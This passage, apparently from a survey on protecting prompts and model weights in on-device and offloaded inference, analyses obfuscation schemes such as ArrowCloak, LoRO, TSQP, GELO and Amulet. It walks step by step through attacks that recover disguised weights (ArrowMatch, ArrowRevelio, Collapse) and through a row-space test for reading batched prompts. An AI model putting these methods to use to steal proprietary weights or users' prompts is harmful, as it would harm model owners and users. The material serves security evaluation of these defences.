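An estimator is unbiased if its errors average to zero for every possible input. Suppose the input is a single number, the hidden state changes twice as fast as the input, and σ = 1. With h = 0.5 and z = 1, the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate must be at least 0.38. With h = 0.1 and z = 0.2, it must be at least 0.495. Every h gives a valid bound, so the client can search for the strongest one and still have a valid bound if the search misses it.

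As h shrinks to zero, the limit in this example approaches 0.5, the value given by the older Cramér-Rao bound. For the variance, that bound is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of the view responds to small changes in the input. The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins version, adopted more recently, doesn't require the network to be smooth and is easier to compute for large models.

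The bound holds at each input, unlike mutual information, which averages over images. Its weakness is that it covers only unbiased estimators. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that this restriction amounts to barring the attacker from using outside information, such as a prior. Suppose a client encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. An unbiased estimate is typically off by 0.25, but an attacker who knows that only 0 and 1 are possible can round to the nearer one and be right 97.7% of the time. Rounding is biased because it would give the wrong average for an input of 0.3, which the client never sends.

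An attacker on a language model rounds in the same way when it looks up the nearest token embedding. It can then use a language model to choose among nearby tokens by how well they fit the sentence. The attacker may therefore recover the text perfectly even when the lower bound on the error of unbiased estimates is large.

The experiments had the same difficulty with images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise reduced classification accuracy from 97.9% to 95.1%. The bounds on the reconstruction error were substantial, but nearly all the pixels are black or white, so rounding would remove most of the error. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bounds came close to ruling out a decent reconstruction, but that much noise reduced accuracy from 70% to 50%.

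On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the bounds were useless. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested two standard networks, and the noise reduced their accuracy from 57% to 54% and from 64% to 54%. At these noise levels, the bounds do not rule out reconstructions that a person could not tell from the originals, though this does not prove that anyone can produce them.

For further protection, they suggest sending the server fewer numbers. Without noise, an attacker can reconstruct a complete image only if the server receives at least as many numbers as the image contains, which it did in all these experiments. Sending fewer numbers helps less with text, because a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A few moderately precise numbers can convey that much, and the model usually receives thousands for each token.

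## Disguised weights beside a secure processor: ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO

ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO address the second setting from the first section, hiding a network's weights from the customer whose device runs it. Unlike a client's prompt, which is new each time, the weights a company ships stay the same for months, so the customer has that long to study different disguises of them.

### Why the TEE needs a graphics chip

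The TEE of a phone or computer usually runs on the main processor and has little memory. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit of 128 MB and reports that running a whole model inside the TEE takes 112 times as long as running it without protection. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying activations by weights accounts for about 66% of a language model's computation, the products inside attention for about 25%, and everything else for less than 8%. The device's graphics processor (GPU) therefore computes the matrix products, and the TEE computes the small remainder. Some recent server GPUs have TEEs, but most consumer devices lack such GPUs.

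For an n × n weight matrix W and a prompt of l tokens, the product XW takes n²l multiplications. The TEE releases a disguised matrix W̃, the GPU computes XW̃, and the TEE corrects the result to XW. The correction must take far fewer than n²l multiplications, or the TEE could compute XW itself. This rules out adding a fully random matrix R to W (a dense mask), because the TEE would have to compute XR to subtract it.

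The device's owner can record both W̃ and the input sent to the GPU (which the TEE normally masks separately), along with their product, and can do so again whenever the TEE changes the key. The owner can also work out which public model the company started from, and can query the finished model to collect labelled examples, up to 1% of the original training set. With these examples, the owner can fine-tune the public model into a surrogate without using W̃. Designers accept this black-box attack as unavoidable and aim to ensure that W̃ gives the owner no further advantage.

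### Four cheap disguises

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe seven published schemes as combinations of four operations:

- A sparse mask S is a matrix that is zero almost everywhere. The TEE releases W + S and later subtracts XS.
- A low-rank mask L = ABᵀ is the product of two thin matrices with r columns each. It can change every entry of W, but all its columns are combinations of the r columns of A. The TEE subtracts (XA)Bᵀ, which takes only about 2rnl multiplications.
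- Column scaling multiplies each column of W by a number of its own. In matrix form this is WD, where D is diagonal, and the TEE divides the columns of the result by the same numbers.
- Column permutation reorders the columns to give WΠ, and the TEE puts the columns of the result back in order.

The table shows six of the seven schemes.

| Scheme | Disguise | Key |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask on about 0.002% of the weights | Fixed |
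| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Refreshed |
| SOTER | Scaling | Refreshed |
| TSQP | Scaling of specially trained weights | Fixed |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | Fixed |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | Refreshed |

LoRO builds the masks for all its layers from a few shared factors, so the TEE stores megabytes of masks instead of gigabytes. Its designers report that a protected model takes 1.49 times as long as an unprotected one. TSQP is designed to protect quantized models, which suit phones because they need less memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that earlier disguises were incompatible with quantization. TSQP also trains the released weights to differ from the public ones. Its computation returns to the TEE at every non-linear layer, and *Amulet* saves time by avoiding these transfers.

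### Matching columns to the public model

Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a weight column. Wang and colleagues found that the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between a private column and the public column it came from averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest public column and 0.995 for a random one. Permutation moves a column and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction.

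Suppose the public columns are (3.1, 0.9, 1.2), (−1, −3.1, 5) and (−2.1, 2, −3), and fine-tuning turns them into the private columns (3, 1, 1), (−1, −3, 5) and (−2, 2, −3). The TEE multiplies these by 3, 1 and 2 and shuffles them, so the GPU receives

(−4, 4, −6), (9, 3, 3) and (−1, −3, 5).

The attacker compares (9, 3, 3) with the three public columns and finds cosines of 0.998, −0.06 and −0.53, so (9, 3, 3) must come from the first. Shrinking it to that column's length gives (3.12, 1.04, 1.04). This vector has exactly the same direction as the private column and nearly the same length, and a little fine-tuning can correct the difference.

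Wang and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. A matrix with 768 columns has 768! possible orders, or about 2⁶²⁵⁹, but ArrowMatch needs only 768² ≈ 590,000 comparisons to find the right one. They tested it on five schemes, including SOTER, TransLinkGuard and TSQP with its specially trained weights. On average, the surrogates were 1.67 times as accurate as black-box surrogates, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the undisguised weights.

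Other attacks had also used the public model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) described one on ShadowNet, a scheme that adds masks from a limited random set and permutes the columns. Before proposing LoRO, Xiong and colleagues attacked earlier schemes by matching similar columns, estimating scales from variances and locating sparse masks as anomalies. The ArrowCloak and LoRO groups both concluded that a disguise had to change whole columns, and used low-rank masks to do so.

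### ArrowCloak's mask and its hardness argument

ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed as the answer to ArrowMatch, adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to every column. The vector is itself a secret combination of the private columns. If wᵢ is a private column, the TEE releases

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

with secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ, and then shuffles the columns. To correct the GPU's result, the TEE needs only one extra product, Xv, which takes nl multiplications.

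In the example, the three private columns sum to v = (0, 0, 3). Adding 10v to the second released column changes it to (9, 3, 33), whose cosines with the public columns are 0.59, 0.72 and −0.78. ArrowMatch would now wrongly choose the second public column. In Wang and colleagues' tests against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than a black-box attack.

They also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In LWE, an attacker receives a random matrix A and the vector As + e, computed modulo a fixed number, and must find the secret s despite the small random errors e. Wang and colleagues wrote ArrowCloak in a similar form,

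W_pre = W_obf·H⁻¹ + (W_pre − W_vic),

where W_pre, W_vic and W_obf are the public, private and disguised weights, and H combines the secret operations. The changes from fine-tuning take the place of the errors.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, give several reasons why this proves nothing about ArrowCloak. Writing an ArrowCloak problem as an LWE problem could at best show that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. A hardness proof must show the reverse, that any successful attack on ArrowCloak could be used to solve LWE. LWE is also believed to be hard when the matrix A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both the matrix and the errors depend on the private weights. Finally, the conversion from real numbers to integers leaves the two sides of the equation on different scales.

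Wang and colleagues had checked that the fine-tuning changes look normally distributed and are large enough, but they did not test how the changes relate to the rest of the equation. Liu and colleagues tested a BERT model in which all 73 protected layers passed both checks, and their attack still recovered the order of every column.

### Removing the mask from one disguised matrix

The ArrowRevelio attack works because every column of a matrix has a mask in the same direction, v. With hundreds of columns and large random multiples of v, the released columns vary far more along v than in any other direction. The attacker subtracts the average column and computes the singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the columns vary along them. The top direction estimates v, up to length and sign, and in three real models the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

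The attacker then ignores that direction in both the released and the public columns, which in the example means dropping the third coordinate. The released column becomes (9, 3), whose cosines with the shortened public columns are 0.999, −0.59 and −0.47, so the attacker again finds the correct match.

To rebuild the private column, the attacker fits (9, 3, 33) as a multiple of the public column plus a multiple of the mask direction. The best fit is 2.94 times (3.1, 0.9, 1.2) plus 29.5 times (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the mask part and dividing by 2.94 gives (3.06, 1.02, 1.2), while the true column is (3, 1, 1). The first two numbers recover the private fine-tuning, apart from a small error in scale. The third is the public value, because the mask hides the private one.

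Losing one direction out of hundreds hardly affects the column matching. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.92% to 100% of the matches on six combinations of model and task. The three rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack needed no queries or training data, and on BERT it took under 12 seconds.

A mask of higher rank covers more directions. The table shows the results Liu and colleagues got by raising the rank on BERT, whose masked columns have 768 coordinates. The last column compares the TEE's correction work with the work it would do if it computed all the protected products itself.

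| Mask rank | Columns matched | Agreement with the private model | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. At that rank, using the GPU would give the TEE no benefit.

ArrowRevelio also needs the right public model. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained GPT-2 instead of the one the private model came from, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the surrogate's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 51.8%. An attacker with several candidate models can still pick the right one, because it produces much clearer matches.

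### One formula for every combination

Designers could respond by combining the four disguises in some new order, or by using each of them several times. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never leads to anything new. Every combination cheap enough for the TEE has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

with one sparse mask, one low-rank mask, one scaling and one permutation. The proof rewrites any sequence of steps in this form:

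1. Multiply out the brackets. For example, (W + L)D becomes WD + LD. Scaling or permuting the columns of a low-rank mask leaves it low-rank, and doing the same to a sparse mask leaves it sparse.
2. Move every scaling ahead of every permutation. Swapping two columns and then doubling the first has the same effect as doubling the second and then swapping them. In general ΠD = D′Π, where D′ = ΠDΠ⁻¹ contains the same numbers in another order.
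3. Merge operations of the same kind. Two scalings make one scaling and two permutations make one permutation. The sum of two low-rank masks has at most their combined rank, and the sum of two sparse masks has at most their combined number of non-zero entries.
4. The result is WDΠ + L* + S*. Multiplying the two masks by (DΠ)⁻¹ moves them inside the bracket next to W.

In ArrowCloak, for example, the TEE releases (WD₁ + v**1**ᵀD₂)Π, where **1** is a column of n ones and D₁ and D₂ contain the numbers pᵢ and qᵢ. This equals (W + L)D₁Π with the rank-one mask L = v**1**ᵀD₂D₁⁻¹.

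Zhou and colleagues call the general form the "security boundary" of the four disguises, meaning that no member of the family is stronger than this form, which may itself be insecure. An attacker who faces only a permutation could add the other disguises to the released matrix and then run any attack that works on the full form. The formal version of this argument assumes that the attacker can imitate everything the full scheme would reveal. An attack on the general form therefore threatens the whole family, including combinations that nobody has proposed yet. The family does not include GroupCover, which mixes whole groups of columns and puts a much heavier load on the TEE.

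### Collapse: comparing several disguises of the same weights

The attack that Zhou and colleagues built against the general form, Collapse, uses matrices recorded under different keys:

W̃ₜ = (W + S + Lₜ)DₜΠₜ, for t = 1, …, T.

The other three disguises change with each key, but the sparse mask stays the same, as it does in the schemes that use one. Collapse has three stages, and only the last needs the public model.

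In the first stage, the attacker works out which columns in different views come from the same private column. To do this, the attacker uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its columns. Suppose each mask has rank 2, and the attacker puts 32 columns from one view beside 32 from another. The two masks contribute 2 + 2 = 4 directions, and each distinct column of W + S contributes one more. If both blocks contain the same 32 private columns, the rank is 32 + 4 = 36. If they share only 20, there are 44 distinct columns and the rank is 48. Scaling and shuffling don't change the rank.

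The attacker starts with two random blocks and swaps columns in one of them whenever this lowers the rank, until both blocks contain the same private columns. The attacker then finds which columns correspond by removing one from each block, since the remaining columns still match only if the removed two correspond. Finally, the attacker tests the columns outside the blocks by adding one from each view at a time.

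The second stage removes the low-rank masks using four aligned views, grouped into two pairs. From each pair, the attacker takes two separate blocks of columns. The blocks contain different private columns but the same masks, so they share only the mask directions. The attacker uses these directions to find the part of each column that the masks do not affect. Because the two pairs have different masks, the attacker can recover the part hidden in one pair from the other.

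With a single view in the running example, the attacker had to rely on the public value of 1.2 because the mask hid the third coordinate. Suppose the next key masks the first coordinate instead, so that the same private column appears as 2·(3, 1, 1) + (24, 0, 0) = (30, 2, 2). The old view, (9, 3, 33), shows that the first two coordinates are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the new view shows that the last two are equal. The attacker can therefore conclude, without the public model, that the private column is a multiple of (3, 1, 1). For real matrices, the attacker solves a small system of linear equations for each column to recover (W + S)D for one of the keys.

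In the third stage, the attacker matches the columns to the public model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and sets their lengths accordingly. Entries unusually far from their public values probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with those values. Fine-tuning on at most 1% of the original amount of training data corrects the remaining errors.

In three runs on BERT with all four disguises applied, the first stage aligned every column, and the second stage recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity. The third stage returned every column to its original position and found 99.2% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

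### How good the copies are

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Collapse's surrogates. Zhou and colleagues tested classification of images (CIFAR-100), sentence pairs (MNLI and QNLI) and film reviews (SST-2). "All four" is the general form. The "private weights" column shows the accuracy an attacker with the undisguised weights achieves after the same fine-tuning, and the last column shows the accuracy of the black-box attack.

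| Model and task | LoRO | TSQP | TransLinkGuard | ArrowCloak | All four | Private weights | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 45.8 |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 90.6 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 58.2 |
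| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 84.8 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 89.3 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 93.4 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 69.5 |
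| Average | 90.6 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 62.5 |

No surrogate was more than three points worse than one made from the private weights. The differences between schemes are small, and each number comes from a single run, so the table does not show which scheme is hardest to break. The table omits SOTER, but its scaling is a special case of the general form. The tests covered only the disguise of the weight matrices, not the other protections in the published systems.

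Designers of earlier schemes had usually tested them with a much weaker attack, which fine-tunes the disguised weights as if they were an ordinary model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this attack averaged about 40%, far below the black-box result. The disguised weights are a poor starting point for training, but they can still contain a lot of information. LoRO's designers reported that it reduced stealing to 0.94 times the black-box level, whereas Collapse reached 1.45 times.

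### New keys for the same weights

Replacing the key for the KV-Cloak cache, described in an earlier section, made the attacker's old calibration useless because each key protected new prompts. On a customer's device, every key protects the same weights, so old views of the disguised weights remain useful and each new one gives the attacker more equations in the same unknowns. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the key more often can make these schemes weaker.

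Keeping one key forever would not be safe either. A single view is enough for ArrowRevelio to break ArrowCloak and for ArrowMatch to break permutation and scaling. A fixed low-rank mask would hide the part of each column along the mask directions from both attacks, but this part is too small to matter at the low ranks that make these schemes fast.

With BERT, a rank above 128 would stop Collapse in its published form, because the attack's second stage needs 6r independent directions for rank r and BERT has only 768 coordinates. At rank 128, the TEE would already do a quarter of the work of computing everything itself. Changing the sparse mask with every key may not help much. Zhou and colleagues describe how to locate the mask's entries by repeating the rank test on small sets of rows, although they report no experiment with this version.

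### Low-rank masks on random and real weights

Low-rank masks do have a strong security theorem, but it holds only on average over random matrices. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies matrices with entries in a finite number system, each hidden by a fresh mask drawn independently of the matrix. If the hidden matrix is uniformly random with entries of zero or one, and the mask has rank 10, even an attacker with unlimited computing power has less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any given entry correctly.

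For a particular matrix, the same mask gives almost no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that if r is small compared with n, a rank-r mask cannot satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a single changed entry unless δ is close to 1, and at δ = 1 the definition permits any leak. For zeros and ones with n = 768, r = 2 and ε = 1, their bound requires δ to be at least 0.99.

A released matrix rules out every candidate that differs from it by a matrix of rank greater than r. If an attacker knows that the hidden matrix is one of two, and the two differ by a matrix of rank greater than 2r, no released matrix is compatible with both. The attacker can then always tell which one is hidden, so guarantee (2) of the first section fails completely. The argument also holds over the real numbers. A company's customer is much closer to this attacker than to one who faces a random matrix, because the public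 model already reveals the approximate values of the private weights.

### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises to remove the invariant that Collapse exploits. One replaces each column with a combination of two columns, so that no released column has a private column's direction. The other does the same to the rows and transforms the input to match. The TEE releases

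M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W,

where M_X and M_W are mixing matrices with very few non-zero entries. Their inverses are equally sparse, so they are cheap to undo. On one block of BERT, the extended scheme took 903 milliseconds and ArrowCloak took 923.

Against Collapse, the surrogates for nine combinations of model and task were on average exactly as accurate as black-box surrogates, but the ratio of the two accuracies ranged from 0.78 to 1.31. An attacker who would get a ratio below 1 can ignore the disguised weights and use the black-box attack instead, so these results should not offset those above 1. Counting them as 1 raises the average to about 1.06. The highest ratio came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, where the surrogate reached 66.9% accuracy and the black-box attack 51.2%. Black-box accuracy on this task was close to guessing, so part of the gain may be luck in fine-tuning.

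Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new disguises. They state that they claim no formal security for the extension, and they leave attacks on M_X and M_W to future work.

An adapted attack might start from another invariant. The example construction in their paper mixes columns and rows in pairs, using 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1. Where a pair of rows meets a pair of columns in W + L + S, mixing changes all four entries but preserves their determinant, except perhaps its sign. An attacker who removed the low-rank mask could try to match these determinants to the public model's. Nobody appears to have tested this, and random scales in the mixing matrices would disturb it, but ArrowCloak also resisted the attack it was designed to stop.

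## Fresh masks for every batch: GELO and Amulet

Many of the attacks described so far relied on a reused key. For example, when Yi and colleagues replaced the matrices that KV-Cloak reuses, their earlier calibration recovered less than 1% of tokens. GELO draws a new secret matrix for every batch of tokens. Amulet, which hides a company's weights from its customers, applies a new mask to every input but disguises the weights only once. Customers therefore never get several disguised versions of the same weights, which Zhou and colleagues combined to break other schemes.

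### Mixing the tokens of a batch

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, designed their scheme for a data centre with a few GPUs that have a TEE and many cheaper ones that do not. The model is open-weight, and the adversary can read everything in an ordinary GPU's memory. A trusted GPU runs most of the model but hands over the multiplications that produce queries, keys and values. Let H be the matrix of hidden states for a batch of n tokens, with d numbers per token. One multiplication by a weight matrix W takes three steps:

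1. The TEE draws a random invertible n × n matrix A and sends U = AH.
2. The ordinary GPU computes UW.
3. The TEE multiplies the result by A⁻¹ and gets A⁻¹AHW = HW.

ConjFormer and AloePri multiply hidden states on the right, which mixes the coordinates of each token and forces the client to disguise the weights to match. GELO multiplies on the left, so each row of U combines all the tokens in the batch, often from several users. The weights W stay the same, so a new key doesn't require a new copy of the model, and the server has no disguised weights to compare with the public ones.

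A fresh A defeats any attack that learns a key from one batch and applies it to another, such as the calibration of KV-Cloak. It also stops a server from building a codebook of disguised vectors, because the same token looks different each time. Belikov and Fedotov express this as

I(H_t; U₁, …, U_T) = I(H_t; U_t),

meaning that the other batches add no information about batch t. When they ran a form of independent component analysis (ICA) on ten batches together, it did no better than on one.

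### Testing a candidate token

Every row of U is a linear combination of the rows of H, and because A is invertible, every row of H is also a linear combination of the rows of U. U and H therefore have the same row space, the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding a matrix's rows.

Suppose a batch consists of "fever", with hidden state (1, 2, 0), and "rash", with (0, 1, 1). The TEE draws A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the server receives (2, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 1). These two vectors span a plane, and (2, −1, 1) is perpendicular to it. The server multiplies each candidate's hidden state by this perpendicular vector:

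| Candidate | Hidden state | Product with (2, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 2, 0) | 0 |
| rash | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| piano | (2, 1, 1) | 4 |
| invoice | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Only the two tokens in the batch give zero. The server never learns A, and the test works for every A.

GELO runs the first few layers inside the TEE, so the server cannot take its candidates directly from the public embedding table. But it can run the public model on each possible first token and check whether the hidden state at the offloaded layer lies in the row space. It can then test every possible second token after each accepted first token, as in the vocabulary matching of Thomas and colleagues. Other users' tokens add dimensions to the row space without removing the ones the server is looking for.

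The test needs a batch with fewer tokens than d, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. With 512 tokens, a vector in a random direction has on average one eighth of its squared length inside the row space, so a wrong candidate should fail clearly. Real hidden states are less spread out than random vectors. Belikov and Fedotov measured an effective dimension of about 123 at the tenth layer, so wrong candidates would come closer to passing, and rounding in 16-bit arithmetic would make them still harder to distinguish from correct ones. If the batch contains 4,096 linearly independent hidden states, the row space contains every vector and the test can't rule out any candidate.

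Belikov and Fedotov note that mixing preserves rank, but they did not test candidates against the row space, so this attack's accuracy is unknown. They argue that GELO is secure because, for any invertible matrix R, the pair AR⁻¹ and RH gives the same U as A and H, so the server cannot tell H from RH. In the example, the rows (2, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 1) are another valid solution, but neither is the hidden state of any token. The ambiguity protects the user only if the server doesn't know which vectors are plausible, as with the theorem of Semenov and colleagues about rotated data. Two batches with different row spaces can never produce the same U, so GELO fails guarantee (2) of the first section even though it never reuses a key.

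The row space also weakens the claim about several batches, which holds only if their hidden states are independent. Suppose a second batch contains "fever" and "invoice". Its plane meets the first one in the line through (1, 2, 0), which is the direction of "fever", and the server finds this line without guessing candidates. In three dimensions, any two planes through the origin share a line, but in 4,096 dimensions, two 512-dimensional spaces normally share no line unless the batches have a hidden state in common. Belikov and Fedotov found that 16.4% of ten million hidden states from web text were duplicates. Nearly all came from markers at the start and end of texts, and without these the share was 0.148%. Standard instructions at the start of many prompts would raise this share, unless the server caches those instructions.

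### Shield vectors and the attacks on GELO

An orthogonal A is quick to invert and adds little rounding error, but it reveals HᵀH exactly, because UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH. This matrix shows the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Belikov and Fedotov suggest two remedies.

The first is a non-orthogonal A, which makes HᵀH harder to recover but may not hide it. For example, if A has independent standard normal entries, the squared length of Uv divided by n estimates the squared length of Hv for any direction v. With 512 tokens, the estimate is typically off by about 6%.

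The second remedy is to keep A orthogonal and add "shield" rows of random numbers to H before mixing. Belikov and Fedotov recommend making about 5% of the rows shields, each four to ten times as long as an average hidden state. The server then sees only the sum of the real HᵀH and the shields' contribution. But shields do little against the row-space test. In a batch of 512 rows, they would account for about 26 dimensions, and making them longer doesn't change the space they span.

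Shields worked well against ICA. With at least 256 tokens and shields of ordinary length, ICA recovered one token in twenty with a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more to its true hidden state, although the median was only about 0.5. With shields ten times as long, the 95th percentile was below 0.28.

Belikov and Fedotov also gave the attacker some of the hidden states in a batch. Knowing 100 of them did not help ICA recover the others, and recovery improved only when the attacker knew over 90%. These attacks subtract or project out the known states and treat the rest as unknown signals. They don't use the public model to generate candidates.

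A trained network was better at detecting which texts had contributed to a batch. The table shows the share of probability the network gave to the right texts (chance is 6%), using candidate embeddings from two models.

| Shields | Length | Llama 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, similar to hidden states | 1× | 82% | 76% |
| 5%, Gaussian | 5× | 70% | 70% |
| 5%, Gaussian | 10× | 50% | 39% |
| 5%, similar to hidden states | 10× | 23% | 26% |
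| 1–14%, similar to hidden states | 5–30× | 7% | 54% |

Belikov and Fedotov attribute this leakage to weak shielding, but the second, third and fourth rows are within the range they recommend. Detecting a known document is easier than reading an unknown prompt, but it could still reveal, for example, that someone is asking about a leaked report.

Another network tried to recover individual hidden states. It scored about 7%, close to chance, when a batch mixed 32 to 64 short texts without shields. With four texts of 64 tokens each and Gaussian shields at five times the normal length, it scored 27%, and different training settings raised this to 41%. The number of texts in a batch therefore appears to matter more than the shields. The jump to 41% also suggests that some of the failures occurred because the network is hard to train. Belikov and Fedotov say they offer no cryptographic proof.

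### The cost of a new matrix

GELO's top token matched the unprotected model's every time in 32-bit arithmetic and 98.8% of the time in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. In a test with two processes on separate GPUs, GELO took about 20% longer than unprotected offloading for batches of 256 or 512 tokens. The overhead was 33% at 4,096 tokens, where the row-space test could stop working, and 50% at 8,192.

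Moving data took most of the time in this test. At 512 tokens, the trusted side spent 2.8 milliseconds creating, applying and removing A, while the multiplication it offloaded took 0.44 milliseconds. On these figures, a trusted GPU of similar speed would finish sooner if it did the multiplication itself. A fuller prototype on four RTX 3090 cards processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 for a single card running the model locally. Belikov and Fedotov attribute the slowdown to unoptimised data transfer. In both tests, ordinary GPUs stood in for the TEE.

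### Changing the key every hour

*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) hides both a company's model and a client's data from a cloud provider. The TEE multiplies the embeddings X by a secret orthogonal matrix R and the weights by R⁻¹. It replaces R every hour or after a set number of inferences, rather than keeping it permanently or changing it for every batch. Each replacement takes less than ten seconds for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

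The new secret keys are meant to stop the provider from matching the frequencies of disguised tokens with those of English words. The provider can still count repeated vectors between hourly key changes, as a ConjFormer server can. More seriously, R cancels when the GPU multiplies XR by R⁻¹W, so the attention queries, keys and values are exposed outside the TEE. In the first layer of GPT-2, these depend only on the token and its position, so the provider can count repeats across any number of secret key changes.

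Frikha and colleagues argue that the provider has four equations for five unknown matrices (X and the attention layer's four weight matrices), so there are infinitely many solutions. This assumes that the provider knows nothing about the weights. If the company started from a public model, the provider can put the public weights into the equations and solve for an approximate X. Frikha and colleagues tested no attacks because they consider the usual ones impossible when only the data owner can query the model.

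Accuracy tests by Frikha and colleagues are relevant to GELO's first remedy. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least, and it equals 1 for orthogonal matrices. When they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 with matrices of condition number 128, accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 16.8% to 14.7%. With a condition number of 160, accuracy fell to 0.3%. GELO doesn't train the model, so it accumulates less error, but Belikov and Fedotov still suggest keeping the condition number below 100.

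### Amulet: two visits to the TEE

In *Amulet*, the GPU runs the whole network in disguised form, and the TEE acts only at the start and end of each query. Before the first query, the TEE draws secret invertible matrices Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with entries between −1 and 1, and releases the weights of each linear layer i as

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ.

For each query X, it draws two fresh random matrices, P and T. It sends P(X − T)Q₀ together with a correction, PTW₁Q₁, that it prepared in advance. The GPU multiplies by W̃₁ and adds the correction:

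P(X − T)Q₀ · Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁ + PTW₁Q₁ = PXW₁Q₁.

The additive mask T prevents users from controlling what the GPU receives, but it has to be fresh each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers all the model's weights from a scheme that builds its noise from a fixed set of vectors.

The GPU cannot correctly apply a function such as ReLU to numbers that P and Q have mixed. The TEE therefore supplies matrices that replace this mixing with a shuffle. These matrices also turn each number into a block of copies multiplied by random positive factors, and shuffle again. ReLU commutes with positive scaling, so the GPU can apply it to the copies and then restore the previous masks.

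On a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and an RTX 2070 Super graphics card, queries took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. This was eight to nine times as fast as running everything inside the enclave and about twice as fast as TSQP. Preparing fresh masks for each GPT-2 Small query takes another 0.7 seconds, but the device can do this while idle. The disguised ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes up 677 MB instead of 223 MB.

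### A proof of zero information

*Amulet* claims that for each linear layer and any polynomial number of queries t,

I(W; O₁, …, O_t) = 0,

where Oᵢ is what the adversary observes at that layer during query i. A similar theorem says that the GPU learns nothing about the inputs of the non-linear functions. If both were true for the whole network together, Amulet would satisfy even guarantee (3), with ε = 0, apart from what the final answers reveal.

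The proof assumes that the masks are independent and uniformly random invertible matrices. According to the proof, for any W and any W̃, some pair of masks turns W into W̃, so seeing W̃ leaves every W as likely as before. To support the theorem, the paper compares summary statistics for the original and disguised weights, but it reports no attack experiments. The checks below are an independent analysis of the paper's formulas.

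No uniform distribution exists over all invertible real matrices, and drawing entries between −1 and 1 does not make every masked value equally likely. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight w, which the TEE releases as ws/q, with s and q uniform between −1 and 1. The released number has an absolute value above 10 half the time if w = 10, but only 5% of the time if w = 1. Both weights can produce the same number, but that number is still evidence about which weight the layer has.

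Even with ideal masks, W̃ has the same rank as W, so the claim that any W can produce any W̃ is false. Trained weight matrices usually have full rank, so the leak is small in practice.

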